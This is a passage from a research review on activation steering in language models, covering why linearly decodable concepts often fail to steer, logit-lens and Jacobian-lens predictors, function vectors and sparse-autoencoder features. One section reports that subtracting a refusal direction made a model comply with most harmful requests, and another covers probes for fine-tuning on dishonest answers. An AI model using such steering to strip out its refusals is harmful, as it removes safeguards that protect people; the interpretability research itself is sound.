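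## Concepts that can be decoded but not steered

In several recent studies, researchers could decode a property from a model's activations but could not control the related behaviour by steering along the direction they found. These failures matter for prediction because good separation between positive and negative activations would have suggested that steering would work. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which function vectors steer a model even though the logit lens can't decode the task from its activations.

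### Three properties

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. The paper studies a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. In its example, a robot receives the instruction "pick up the red mug", and a linear probe estimates the height of the target object.

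- Weak decodability means that the probe is accurate on new data of the same kind as its training data.
- Strong decodability means that the same probe stays accurate, without retraining, when the experimenter changes the inputs on which the property depends. If the instruction now names a blue bowl, the probe should give the bowl's height.
- Steerability means that shifting the activation until the probe reads a new value makes the model act as it would if that value were real.

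If every instruction in the data names the red mug, a probe that always finds the red mug passes the first test but fails the second. A probe can also pass the first two tests and fail the third. Suppose two coordinates of the activation always have the same value, but the later layers use only the second coordinate. A probe that reads the first coordinate is right on every input, but adding to that coordinate doesn't change the model's behavior. Steering with the mean difference would work here because it changes both coordinates.

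In the real experiment, the property was task progress, the share of a robot's task that remains. A probe at layer 0 of the model π0.5 explained 95% of the variance in progress, but its reading hardly changed when Bhardwaj and colleagues swapped the object in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple. A second probe, trained at layer 10 on examples with swapped instructions, responded to the swap but explained only 33% of the variance.

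The steering test again used the layer-0 direction, which had failed the counterfactual test. It shifted the activation by the equivalent of 20% of the task and compared the robot's movements with those from the matching later moment of a demonstration. The movements did not match, and probes at later layers detected no change in progress. The experiment therefore does not show that a strongly decodable property resisted steering. The test was also very hard to pass, because the arm and the objects are in different places later in the task, so the correct movement would differ even if the model relied on its progress estimate.

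The failure may also be due to the formula for the shift. To raise a probe's output w·a + b by Δ, the researchers add (Δ/|w|²)w, the shortest vector that does so. A real change in progress could move the activation much further. The researchers also tried only one layer and one strength.

Another of their tests gives better evidence that a model can represent an instruction without acting on it. When they changed the fruit named in the instruction, the layer-10 activations reflected the new instruction, but the robot still reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes.

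### Separation from a correlated cue

Two sets of activations can separate because of something that merely accompanies the property of interest. For example, if the positive answer in a contrast dataset is always B, the answer letter separates the activations. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) describes a less obvious case.

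Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. In cross-validation, a linear probe distinguished the two copies' activations with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 for every model. With shuffled labels the AUROC was about 0.5, and differences in answer length did not explain the result.

The probe seems to detect dishonesty, but Zolfaghari also fine-tuned two control copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe separated these almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Fine-tuning alone is evidently enough to make two copies distinguishable. The direction separating the controls had an average cosine similarity below 0.05 with the honesty direction, which Zolfaghari takes as evidence that the two are largely distinct. However, fine-tuning could separate each pair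 of copies along a different direction, so the low similarity doesn't rule out that the honesty probe detects an effect of fine-tuning unrelated to honesty.

Rewording the questions reduced the AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59. A general signal of dishonesty should persist after rewording, so most of the separation probably came from something else. The copies in this test may have had different fine-tuning settings from the originals, which could explain part of the drop.

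The steering test was inconclusive. Zolfaghari scaled the mean difference to one or two times the length of the activation and added it to the honest copy's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding this vector raised the share of wrong answers from 53% to about 80%, but subtracting it at the lower strength also raised the share, to 78%. Many of the sampled answers were short strings repeated dozens of times, which makes the automatic scores unreliable.

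The layer may also have been a poor choice. Zolfaghari steered at the layer where the probe had the highest AUROC. In four models this was one of the first three layers, because the AUROC reached 1 almost immediately. A measure with no upper limit, such as the Fisher ratio, would have favoured later layers. This ratio compares the gap between the class means with the spread within the classes, and it grew with depth, peaking at the last layer in Gemma 2 9B.

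This case is weak evidence about whether dishonesty can be steered, because the probe may have picked up a correlated cue, and the steering strength or layer may have been unsuitable. A better test of the probe would use several honest and several dishonest copies of the model, each trained on different data with a different random seed. If a probe trained on some copies also worked on the others, traces of a single fine-tuning run could not explain its success.

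### A behaviour that may not depend on the concept

People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fallen share they have not sold, and less after one that is settled. Economists call this the realization effect. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tested for it in Gemma 3 4B. The paper took the mean difference in layer 18 activations between 756 prompts that described an outcome as settled and 756 matched prompts that described it as open.

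The settled prompt lay further along this direction in 91.1% of 756 new pairs, and in 80.6% of 324 pairs that asked for a betting or investment decision. Walsh and Barkett then steered the model on the decision prompts, where it had to give a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating from 1 to 5. Positive steering strengths push towards "settled".

| Strength | Mean change in wager | Mean change in risk rating |
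|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | +0.094 |
| 50 | +7.2 | +0.013 |
| 75 | +8.2 | −0.025 |
| 100 | +15.2 | −0.050 |
| 150 | +12.8 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero throughout, and the mean wager rose with both negative and positive steering. The risk rating fell steadily as the strength went from negative to positive, which is consistent with a very weak steering effect, but without confidence intervals it could also be noise. The zero medians do not rule out a weak effect, because the median stays at zero even if just under half of the answers move in the same direction.

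The steering may have been too weak. The natural gap between settled and open prompts along the direction averaged 417 in the training pairs and 137 in the decision prompts. If these gaps use the same scale as the steering strengths, a strength of 150 is slightly larger than the gap in the decision prompts but only about a third of the ordinary CAA vector. Walsh and Barkett reject this explanation because even weak negative steering should reverse the effect, but a reversal would be visible only if the effect were larger than the noise. The steering may also have failed because they applied it to a single layer at the last token, so later layers could still draw on the description of the loss from earlier tokens.

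Their positive control was also weak. When they asked the model to label each situation as settled or open, changing the steering strength from −100 to +100 raised the share of "settled" labels from 12% to 20%. Accuracy stayed between 51% and 52%, so the model made little use of the distinction even when asked about it directly. Some of these prompts accidentally contained the instruction twice.

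A simpler explanation is that Gemma's wagers hardly depend on whether a loss is settled. In unsteered tests on 25 models, the answers varied with the wording but did not follow the human pattern. Across Gemma's matched pairs, the gap along the direction had almost no correlation with the difference in the wager (0.07) or the risk rating (0.001). Under the definition of steerability above, steering should reproduce the effect of a real change, so if describing the same loss as settled has no consistent effect on the wager, successful steering would have none either.

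### Corrections that differ from question to question

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's wrong answers to medical exam questions. The model answered each training question 10 times, with step-by-step reasoning. Liu sorted the wrong answers into factual errors, faulty reasoning from correct facts, and "overthinking", meaning wrong answers to questions the model answered correctly in at least six of the 10 attempts.

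These categories were only modestly decodable. A classifier identified the right one 51.5% of the time, compared with 34.6% after Liu shuffled the labels. It distinguished overthinking from the other two with 71.6% accuracy, but always guessing "other" would have scored 66.7%. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 62.3%. The abstract wrongly calls the 71.6% figure balanced accuracy. A probe that separated overthinking from correct answers reached 81.5% accuracy.

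Liu tested 29 steering configurations on up to 1,273 new questions, and none reliably raised accuracy. Steering with vectors specific to each type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points at the main strength (95% interval −2.8 to 2.4). Steering along the direction of the 81.5% probe changed it by +1.5 points at one strength, which was not significant, and by −3.8 points at twice that strength. Steering along the average direction from wrong to correct answers lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

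The later layers respond to these directions, because steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the runs that Liu examined in detail. Removing the overthinking direction also lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on a sample of 300 questions, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. A refusal vector made with the same code steered in the expected direction, which rules out a simple programming error. Liu varied the layer, the number of layers, the strength and the sampling temperature, so a bad setting is a less likely explanation here than in the other failures.

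Steering may have failed partly because the signal appears too late. Liu took most of the activations from the last token of a finished answer. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, balanced accuracy was only 54.4%. The direction may therefore describe an error the model has already made rather than the step that leads to it. But vectors made from activations at the end of the question did not help significantly either.

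The most plausible explanation is that each question needs a different correction. One answer must change from B to D and another from A to C, for unrelated medical reasons, and no fixed vector can make both changes. Liu tested a small neural network that computed the steering vector from the current activation, and it raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025). This is weak support because unsteered accuracy varied by more than that between runs, from 64.0% to 67.4%.

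Liu suggests predicting steerability from a vector's specificity, which is the share of its squared length that lies outside the average direction of the three error vectors. Specificity was 0.12 for the overthinking vector, which did not steer the model, and 0.999 for the refusal vector, which did. The low value follows from how similar the error vectors are, since three unit vectors with equal pairwise cosines c each have a specificity of 2(1 − c)/3, or 0.12 at the measured average cosine of 0.82. Almost any unrelated vector, including a random one, would score close to 1, so the refusal vector's score is no more informative.

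### Unread directions and changing directions

A steering vector may fail because the later layers ignore it, or because its effect varies from prompt to prompt. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a way to tell these apart. They measure a concept by the total probability q of the tokens that express it. To first order, adding a vector v changes q by

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

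Here Jv is the resulting change in the logits, and r is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight every token by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, is zero if v has no effect on the later layers. The second, responsiveness, equals √(q(1 − q)), so it is 0.5 when q is 0.5 but only 0.01 when q is 0.0001. A concept that barely fits the context is therefore hard to promote with any vector. The third factor, alignment, is positive if v favours the right tokens and negative if it favours the wrong ones.

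Shafran and Geva tested four models on 50 concepts. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. These results are partly automatic, because the first-order effect is the product of capacity, responsiveness and alignment, but they also show that this formula is useful for pushes of practical size.

They found evidence for both kinds of failure. Capacity was concentrated in a median of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, out of several thousand. Linear probes had only 38% more capacity than random directions, while mean differences had 90% more. Restricting the probes to 128 high-capacity directions improved their median steering score by 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what an ordinary probe uses for detection therefore helps little with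 steering. But the restricted probes often only matched the mean difference, which CAA uses, so unread directions explain the failures of probes better than the failures of CAA.

The best direction for a concept also changed with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from one context and used in another had at most 40% of the alignment of the second context's own best direction. This supports the view that some behaviours need a steering vector that depends on the prompt.

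Steering with the mean difference can fail even when a probe separates the classes perfectly. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones such as "Norlandia". A probe separated them with an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out questions, but the model still made up answers about roughly 70% of the invented entities. Adding the mean difference should have made the model decline to answer more often, but it declined less often. Galeone and colleagues attribute this to differences in prompt structure, another correlated cue.

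They also found two directions that each separated the real and invented entities almost perfectly but had a cosine similarity of 0.11. So detecting a concept well doesn't identify a single direction to steer along. Similarly, *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that probes for the values a text emphasises were nearly perpendicular to the mean-difference directions for the same values.

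### Language, where decoding led to control

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) chose a steering direction by how well it separated two languages, and steering along it did control the output. At each layer of Qwen 3.5 2B and Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Srivastav found the main directions of variation in the activations for 20,000 pairs of translated sentences. The "language axis" was the direction with the largest Cohen's d between the two languages, a measure essentially the same as d'. The table gives the share of characters in Qwen's output that were Chinese when steering was applied at layer 18.

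| Intended switch | Unsteered | Language axis | Random direction, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 0.000 | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| Chinese to English | 0.890 | 0.001 | 0.866 |

Steering also switched the output between English and Spanish, which use the same alphabet, so the axis does more than select a script. Results were similar on Llama, although random pushes at its late layers also changed the language to some extent.

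The control has limits. The English-to-Chinese result in the table required a push five times as large as the natural gap between the languages, although smaller pushes worked at other layers. Switching to Chinese was difficult at layer 12 of Qwen, and steering at the last layer of either model tended to produce repetitive text. Steering could also make the content worse. After a prompt about diabetes research, one steered reply in Spanish only expressed hope that the information would be useful and asked what the question was about.

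Removing the axis from Qwen's early or middle layers left the output in Chinese. Only removing it at the last layer had a large effect, reducing the share of output in Chinese from 0.890 to 0.176. So a direction can control a behaviour at one layer without being necessary for it there, perhaps because the model stores the output language in other directions too.

Steering probably works for language but not for the other concepts because the language of a prompt normally determines the language of the reply, and because the same change of language makes sense on every prompt. Wagers may not depend on whether a loss is settled, and no single correction applies to all wrong medical answers.

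### What remains untested

Bhattarai and Alhanai found their correlations on datasets whose positive and negative examples contain different answers to the same question. In the failures above, the two classes differed in what the prompt described, which fine-tuned copy produced the activations, or whether an answer turned out to be right. Activations can separate in these ways without reflecting anything the model is about to do, so correlations found on contrast pairs may not hold in these cases.

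These cases suggest that poor separation is a warning that steering may fail, but that steering can also fail when separation is good. In Liu's data, the spread within each class was two to four times the gap between the means, and steering failed. In the test with invented places, the classes separated perfectly, and steering still went the wrong way. But researchers are more likely to write about surprising failures than expected successes, so these examples do not show how often well-separated concepts fail to steer.

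None of these studies measured SNR or directional agreement, as defined here, in a case where decoding clearly succeeded and steering clearly failed. Liu's "signal-to-noise ratio" instead measures how much of the gap between the means a push closes. If Liu's spread covers all dimensions, it corresponds to an SNR of roughly 0.03 to 0.13. Zolfaghari's "signal-to-noise ratio" compares the gap with noise added by the experimenter. The Fisher ratio in that study is closer to SNR and was at least 3.2 at every layer, but the accompanying steering test was inconclusive.

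Walsh and Barkett come closest to measuring directional agreement. In 80.6% of their decision-prompt pairs, the settled prompt lies further along the steering direction, which means that the activation difference has a positive cosine with the steering vector. Yet steering produced no clear shift in the wagers. The percentage does not show how large the cosines are, so directional agreement cannot be calculated from it. Anyone with the stored activations for those pairs could calculate both directional agreement and SNR without running another steering experiment.

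## Alignment with the model's output vocabulary

Directional agreement, d' and SNR describe how activations lie relative to one another, but that arrangement may not affect the model's next token. Billa's logit-lens predictor checks whether the activations at some layer already favour the token that expresses the concept. If they do, a mean-difference vector should be able to promote that token; otherwise, it should have little effect.

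### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the model's last two steps, rescaling and multiplying by the output matrix, to the activation at an earlier layer. It needs no training and ranks every token in the vocabulary. For the prompt "2 + 5 =", for example, an experimenter can check at which layer "7" first ranks highest.

The lens skips all the layers between the one it reads and the output. *U-Space* (2026) describes this as treating the skipped layers as the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged. At the last layer there is nothing to skip, so the lens gives the model's own prediction. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that at earlier layers the lens works only if the concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output.

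To first order, the effect of steering is (u⁺ − u⁻)·(Js), where J represents the effect of the later layers. Using the logit lens amounts to replacing J with the identity, which leaves (u⁺ − u⁻)·s. This approximation should be fair near the end of the model and poor in the middle.

### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile consists of three numbers for each layer:

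- Lens accuracy is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct answer first among all tokens.
- The probe gap is the amount by which this accuracy rises when a small trained neural network adjusts the activation before the lens is applied.
- Perturbation sensitivity is the change in the logits per unit of movement when the activation moves by 1% of its length in a random direction.

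Lens accuracy is the main predictor, and the other two are meant to explain failures.

Billa first calculated the profile for five sets of prompts in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. The prompts covered arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as plurals, and analogies. Lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 in every set and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. For arithmetic it was 0.004 at layer 20, 0.26 at layer 21 and 0.69 at layer 23. With the trained network, accuracy was already 0.88 at layer 18.

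Billa takes such gaps as evidence that the model first represents the answer nonlinearly, then converts it into a form the output matrix can use. But part of the gap may come from the network itself. On geography, the network gave the right answer to every prompt while the model answered only 60% correctly, so the network must have learned some of the answers from its training examples.

### Predicting which concepts can be steered

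To compare concepts, Billa used the matched two-answer sets of prompts, with about 88 prompts for each one-token answer. The steering vector was the mean activation for one answer minus the mean for the other. Billa added it to prompts with the other answer, one layer at a time, and recorded the largest rise in the target token's probability. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Concept | Answers | Peak lens accuracy | Largest rise in probability |
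|---|---|---|---|
| Living thing | plant / animal | 0.49 | 0.038 |
| Continent | Europe / Asia | 0.41 | 0.198 |
| Material | metal / wood | 0.38 | 0.167 |
| Parity | even / odd | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| State of matter | solid / liquid | 0.21 | 0.146 |
| Sentiment | positive / negative | 0.13 | 0.019 |
| Size | big / small | 0.07 | 0.024 |
| Age | ancient / modern | 0.00 | 0.000 |

Peak lens accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest rise. This is higher than the correlations for agreement or SNR, but it was measured on much simpler material.

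Much of the correlation comes from concepts for which both lens accuracy and the effect of steering are close to zero. In Gemma, eight of the tested concepts had a peak lens accuracy below 0.05, and steering raised the target's probability by at most 0.008 for each, so low accuracy reliably predicted that steering would fail. Among the 12 concepts with accuracy above 0.1, the rise ranged from 0.006 to 0.198 and the correlation was only 0.52. It was also weak in Pythia 2.8B (0.50), but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in two Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B. These correlations are imprecise because each is based on only 9 to 14 concepts.

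Lens accuracy measured in Gemma 2 2B also predicted how well steering worked in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. These were nearly as high as when Billa measured accuracy in those models themselves. Researchers could therefore screen concepts on a small model, which takes less compute. The result also suggests that lens accuracy mostly reflects a property of the prompts rather than details of the steered model.

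One candidate is how naturally each prompt leads to its answer. If a model would never complete a sentence with "dangerous" or "safe", neither word will rank first in the lens, and moderate steering won't make either word likely. On the five larger sets, peak lens accuracy was 0.47 to 0.95 for prompts the model answered correctly and at most 0.17 for the others. One control would be to predict steering accuracy from the unsteered model's accuracy, without any lens. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a study of function vectors, the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.87 across 12 tasks.

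Vector length may also explain differences in the effect of steering, because Billa added the mean differences without rescaling them. The paper lists the lengths for ten sets of prompts chosen to cover the full range of results. Across these ten, the rank correlation with the effect of steering is 0.68 for length and 0.55 for lens accuracy. The parity vector had a length of 13.9, compared with 112.5 for the continent vector.

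Billa proposes that steering works when the vector itself points towards the target token. The most direct measure of this is the target's logit when the lens is applied to the vector. In three models, that logit correlated with the effect of steering at 0.73 to 0.84, somewhat less than the 0.86 to 0.90 for lens accuracy. If alignment with the output were the whole explanation, the logit should have correlated at least as strongly as lens accuracy did.

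### Choosing a layer

In Gemma 2 2B, steering worked better at layers with higher lens accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 within each of the five larger sets. Both quantities rise towards the end of the model, so depth could account for some of this correlation. Over all five sets together, the rank correlation was 0.78, and the Pearson correlation after controlling for layer number was 0.51. For geography alone, the controlled correlation was 0.37, which was not significant. The control may not remove all of the influence of depth, because it assumes that influence is linear, while both quantities stay near zero for most of the model and then climb steeply.

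Perturbation sensitivity predicted the best layers about as well as lens accuracy did. Its correlation with the effect of steering ranged from −0.73 to −0.99 and was stronger than that of lens accuracy in three of the five sets. Perturbation sensitivity does not involve any particular token, so the success of lens accuracy across layers is not specific evidence for alignment with the vocabulary.

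Billa also compared ways of picking the layer. One was a logistic regression probe, which had a cross-validated accuracy above 93% at every layer. The table shows how much the target's probability rose at the layer picked with each method.

| Prompts | Best possible layer | Highest lens accuracy | Always layer 24 | Highest probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
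| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not tested |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not tested |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Steering at the probe's best layer achieved 87% of the possible effect on arithmetic and 40% on geography, but it failed badly on sequences. Billa concludes that a separating boundary exists at every layer and is little help in predicting where steering will work. This is plausible because the probe scored almost equally well at every layer, which made its choice of best layer nearly arbitrary.

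The probe's accuracy may not even show that the classes were separable. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, "November". If the probe's task was to distinguish those 10 from the rest, always guessing "not November" would be 98% accurate. Testing the probe on equal numbers of each class would be more informative.

Choosing layers by lens accuracy gave the best layer or one almost as good in all five sets, but only because Billa excluded the last layer. Without that exclusion, the choice for geography would have been layer 25, where steering had almost no effect. Always using layer 24 would have kept at least 79% of the possible effect, and lens accuracy improved on that rule only for arithmetic and geography. The results for analogies and word changes are fragile because those vectors came from three and four target prompts, respectively.

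### Three regimes and their exceptions

Billa sorts layers and concepts into three regimes:

- If both the lens and the trained network have low accuracy, the model does not yet represent the concept at that layer, and no steering method will work.
- If only the trained network is accurate, the concept is present in a form the output matrix cannot use. Mean-difference steering fails, but a nonlinear method might work.
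- If lens accuracy is high, mean-difference steering works.

The concept "continent" is the example of success, with a peak lens accuracy of 0.70 in Llama 3.1 8B and a 0.77 increase in the target's probability after steering. Parity is meant to be the example of failure at low accuracy. The paper's introduction gives parity's accuracy as 0.02, but the full results for Gemma list it as 0.265, which is higher than the accuracy for state of matter, a concept that steered well.

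Those figures put parity in the third regime, but steering still fails. Billa explains this by applying the lens to the parity vector, where "odd" ranks below more than 13,000 other tokens. The activations can therefore favour the right answers even when the difference between their means favours neither answer.

The correlation of 0.18 across dissimilar sets of prompts was not significant (p = 0.54). This p-value implies about 14 observations, which would give a 95% interval of −0.39 to 0.65, too wide to show that the relationship disappears. But a user with a new behaviour will rarely have prompts that match those used to set the published thresholds.

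Lens accuracy also requires one correct token per prompt, but many behaviours people want to steer, such as flattery, have no such token. Billa suggests using the first token of a longer answer or adding up the probabilities of several suitable tokens, but has not tested either method systematically.

### Refusal

Refusal has no single correct token either, because a model can refuse with "I", "Sorry" or many other openings. Billa therefore dropped lens accuracy for refusal in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and measured how well the refusal direction separated 40 harmful prompts from 40 harmless ones. Separability was 0.988 at the middle layer, where the paper reports that steering works. Across the eight layers tested, the correlation between separability and the effect of steering was 0.945.

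This result does not fit well with the rest of the paper. Separability is close to the kind of measure that Billa rejects for choosing layers, yet it worked well here. High separability at the middle layer is also not evidence about the output vocabulary. If the lens showed no refusal words there, the second regime would imply that mean-difference steering fails.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) took the mean difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts at layer 12 of Llama 3.2 3B. Applying the logit lens to this vector gave no recognisable refusal words. Yet subtracting it made the model comply with 85% of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse 97% of harmless ones.

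They then traced how refusal vectors act in three models. Attention heads in later layers multiply the steered activation by their own matrices before passing it on, and the logit lens did show words related to harm and refusal when applied to the result. Blocking the vector's direct effect on what the heads pass on weakened steering by an average of 47%, and blocking its direct effect on the MLP, the other main component of each layer, weakened it by 45%. Much of the effect therefore depends on later layers transforming the vector, which the logit lens leaves out.

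### Function vectors that the lens cannot read

*Steerable but Not Decodable* makes a broader case against using the logit lens to predict steering. It tests the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on 12 short tasks, each with eight prompt wordings. The tasks include forming plurals, naming capitals and giving a word's first letter.

For each task and wording, the function vector was the mean activation on 15 prompts with five worked examples minus the mean on the same 15 questions without examples. It is a mean difference, like CAA's vector, whereas Da Silva and colleagues built their function vectors from selected attention heads. The study added the vector at the last token of new questions without examples and reported the best result over all layers and a range of strengths.

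Steering often worked very well. Average accuracy over the eight wordings was 82% to 98% for past tenses and 85% to 100% for plurals, depending on the model. But the top 50 tokens the logit lens gave for the vectors were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aday". On average, only 0.3% to 3.5% of them were correct answers to any question in the task.

The study also applied the lens to the unsteered activations and counted an answer as decodable if it was among the top ten tokens. With a threshold of 10% accuracy for both methods, the 72 combinations of task and model divided as follows:

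| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Lens fails | 10 | 1 |

The gap between steering accuracy and lens accuracy was largest for first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama (96% steering, 5% lens) and capitals in the base Llama (88% and 6%). The steering figures are for the best of the eight wordings.

A stronger decoder, a neural network trained on the activations, could recover the answers in 5 of the 10 cases where only steering had succeeded, after a comparison with shuffled labels. Three of the other five cases are about the colours of objects. The test could hardly have detected anything in those three, because there are only about eight possible colours and a decoder that ignores the object can put nearly all of them in its top ten.

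### Whether the results conflict

The two studies built their vectors from different contrasts. Billa compared prompts that had one answer with prompts that had another, so the vector contained the answer. In one demonstration, a vector from "London" to "Paris" made Gemma 2 2B place Big Ben in Paris when applied at layer 22, where lens accuracy was 0.20, but had no effect at layer 13, where it was zero.

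A function vector for capitals is averaged over prompts with many different answers, so the answers largely cancel and leave something closer to an instruction to name the capital. It has to produce "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, so it cannot work by favouring one fixed set of tokens, and later layers have to combine it with the country's name. In the base Llama, it worked best at layer 4 with one of the wordings, well before the layers where any answer could appear in the lens.

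Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found both routes in one model, Qwen2.5-Math 7B. They trained vectors one layer at a time to improve its mathematical reasoning. The last-layer vector mainly made the model begin its answer with "To", and adding "To" to the prompt gave about 75% of that vector's improvement. Vectors at earlier layers shifted the final activation in directions similar to one another (cosine similarity of at least 0.75) but different from the last-layer shift (about 0.21).

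The gap between lens and steering accuracy in *Steerable but Not Decodable* is also partly due to scoring. The lens result counted as correct only if it matched the first token of the answer, while steering usually counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens. When the task was to give a word's first letter, a reply that merely repeated the word would probably have counted as correct.

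The base Llama's results on capitals show the mismatch. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so the lens should show a correct first token whenever the steered model is about to write one. After steering, the right capital was in the lens's top ten on at most 7.8% of prompts at any later layer, yet 88% of answers with the best wording were scored as correct. In most of those answers, the capital must have come after the first token, or the lens output was checked for the wrong version of the token, such as "Paris" without its leading space.

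Tasks with higher lens accuracy also tend to have higher steering accuracy. Across 11 tasks, the rank correlation between the best lens accuracy and the average steering accuracy is 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the model. This excludes a sentiment task that the study scored differently. The 11 tasks vary more than Billa's controlled concepts, so the relationship seems to extend beyond matched prompts. As before, how well the model does the tasks without steering could explain much of the correlation.

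Billa's specific rules do worse. The threshold of 0.05 would have ruled out the first-letter task in the instruction-tuned Llama and three tasks in the base Llama on which steering reached 40% to 48% accuracy with the best wording. The advice to steer where lens accuracy is highest would have missed the early layers where function vectors work best.

That advice doesn't suit ordinary CAA either. In Billa's four main models, lens accuracy stayed at zero through the first 70% to 80% of the layers, but Braun got strong effects on some behaviours at layer 13 of 32. Lens accuracy is better suited to vectors that promote a particular word in the model's last layers.

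### Including the later layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which also reads activations as tokens but accounts for the later layers. It replaces the identity with J averaged over many prompts and token positions. Multiplying the output matrix by this average gives a direction for each token at each layer.

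These directions can steer a model from its middle layers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested the directions for 300 words at 53% of the depth of 19 language models. In 18 of the models, adding a word's direction made that word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for 92% to 100% of the words. The predicted and measured effects on the other words had an average rank correlation of 0.70.

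The Jacobian lens may therefore help predict whether a CAA vector will work at a middle layer. An experimenter could apply the lens to the vector and check whether the vector favours words that express the behaviour. The words in this test were much easier targets, though, because the researchers built each direction to promote its word.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the Jacobian lens still works mainly with single tokens and gives noisy results in early layers. Averaging J also hides the differences between prompts that make one steering vector push some prompts the wrong way. Because the average is the same for every question, the lens would assign one fixed list of tokens to the capitals vector, even though that vector has to produce a different answer for each country.

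## Predictions for single features and single generations

Directional agreement, d' and SNR each give one number per dataset and layer, regardless of the test prompt or steering strength. These numbers can help predict whether a behaviour will steer well on average, but not which prompts will move the wrong way or at what strength the text will break down. Even in Braun's most steerable datasets, many prompts moved the wrong way. Some researchers have tried to make finer predictions, for single directions from a learned dictionary or for single steered answers.

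### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of learned directions. Its encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b.

Here zⱼ is the strength of feature j, dⱼ is its decoder direction and b is a constant vector. To steer with feature j, an experimenter adds λdⱼ to the activation. The autoencoder learns from ordinary text without labels, so this method needs no contrast pairs, but the experimenter has to choose among tens of thousands of features.

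People usually choose a feature to steer with by looking at the text that activates it, which can be misleading. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to particular tokens, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely. One feature in Gemma 2 responded strongly to the word "primary", but steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model just repeated "school".

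To find output features, Arad and colleagues use the logit lens to get the top 20 tokens for each decoder direction. They then steer strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether those tokens become more likely. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, keeping only features that passed this test raised the score at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546, compared with 0.322 for mean differences. At layer 31, it rose from 0.387 to 0.470. The paper's headline improvement of two to three times is measured against the lower scores that AxBench's creators had published for unfiltered features.

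### Predicting the cost of steering from the weights

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how strongly a feature must be steered to change the model's behaviour. They defined a feature's steering cost as the smallest coefficient that raises the refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They tested coefficients of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20.

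Their main predictor is how crowded a feature's decoder direction is, measured as its average cosine similarity with its 50 nearest neighbours among the other decoder directions. They also recorded its similarity with the nearest neighbour alone. Both measures are calculated directly from the decoder's weights. A negative correlation in the table means more crowded features needed weaker steering.

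| Model and layer | Features in dictionary | Features tested | Never reached threshold | Rank correlation, all tested | Rank correlation, only those that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 16,384 | 100 | 12% | −0.206 | −0.288 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 65,536 | 100 | 11% | −0.394 | −0.435 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 16,384 | 100 | 27% | −0.222 | −0.512 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 16,384 | 100 | not reported | −0.149 | −0.125 |
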